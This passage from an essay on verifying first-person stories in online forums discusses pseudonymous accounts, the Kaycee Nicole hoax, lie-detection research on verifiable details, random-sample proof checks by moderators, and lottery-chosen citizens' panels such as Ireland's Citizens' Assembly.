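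**Lasting pseudonyms.** The Huffington Post changed its rules for commenters twice, so Alfred Moore, Rolf Fredheim and colleagues could compare three systems over tens of millions of comments. At first, anyone could open account after account. From December 2013, users had to confirm their account through Facebook but could keep a pseudonym. From mid-2014, comments appeared under the name on the person's Facebook profile. The researchers scored the complexity of the reasoning in the comments and found it highest in the middle period. Readers and news topics also changed over those years, so the rules may not explain all the difference. But the result suggests that accounts can be hard to replace without making users' names public, which is roughly what a personhood credential offers.

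In a small community, a lasting pseudonym also gives other members something to check. In 2001, readers of a blog by Kaycee Nicole, a teenager with leukaemia, were told that she had died. Members of the forum MetaFilter looked for an obituary and a funeral and found neither, and within days a woman in Kansas admitted that she had invented the girl. This protection can be weak, though. The persona had already deceived people for more than a year, and members began searching only after the reported death, an event that leaves public records. Strangers have no such records to look up when someone claims to have lost eleven weeks of disability payments.

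Psychologists who study lying have found that honest people give more details that someone could verify, such as a named witness or a card payment, than liars do. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher also found that when interviewers warned people that they might check, honest people added more such details and liars did not. A moderator could give the same warning. However, the liars in those experiments had to think up their own details, whereas an operator can get a ward, a date and a reference number from a language model, so the warning works only if somebody does check.

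Moderators can check a random sample of the stories. If a thread has twenty hospital stories, a moderator could pick five at random and ask those commenters for the agency's letter in private. If ten of the twenty are invented, the chance that all five are genuine is under 2%. Only five people would have to show a document, and only to one moderator. The moderator has to choose them, because if commenters volunteered, an operator could easily supply one real patient.

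A moderator must decide what to do when someone declines to give proof. If the moderator treats a refusal as proof of lying, the people with the strongest reasons for privacy will suffer. If the moderator ignores refusals, operators of fake accounts will always refuse. Perhaps the best a moderator can do is publish the count ("five asked, three confirmed, two declined") and let readers judge for themselves.

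**Citizens' panels** bring together members of the public, chosen by lottery, for several days or weekends to question witnesses before recommending anything. An operator cannot join by opening accounts, and the organisers know who everyone is. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to mirror the population, considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. Besides lawyers and doctors, it heard recordings of six women talking about their own experiences. Organisers can check such witnesses beforehand and play their recordings without naming them, so members hear a first-person account that someone has vouched for.

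The lottery needs an honest administrator. In 2018 the company that recruited the Irish members discovered that one of its staff had signed up seven replacements through personal contacts. Panels are also slow and costly, and most people who are invited decline. A panel of a hundred members also cannot replace a forum that anyone can join at any time.

A panel alone would also not be enough to find out how often the rule harms people. If 1% of those under the rule have wrongly lost money, a panel of 100 drawn entirely from them would have more than a one-in-three chance of including nobody affected. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten such people and put the true figure somewhere between roughly 0.5% and 2%, without relying on any of them to post. The forum would still be useful, since someone first has to suggest asking people whether they were in hospital.
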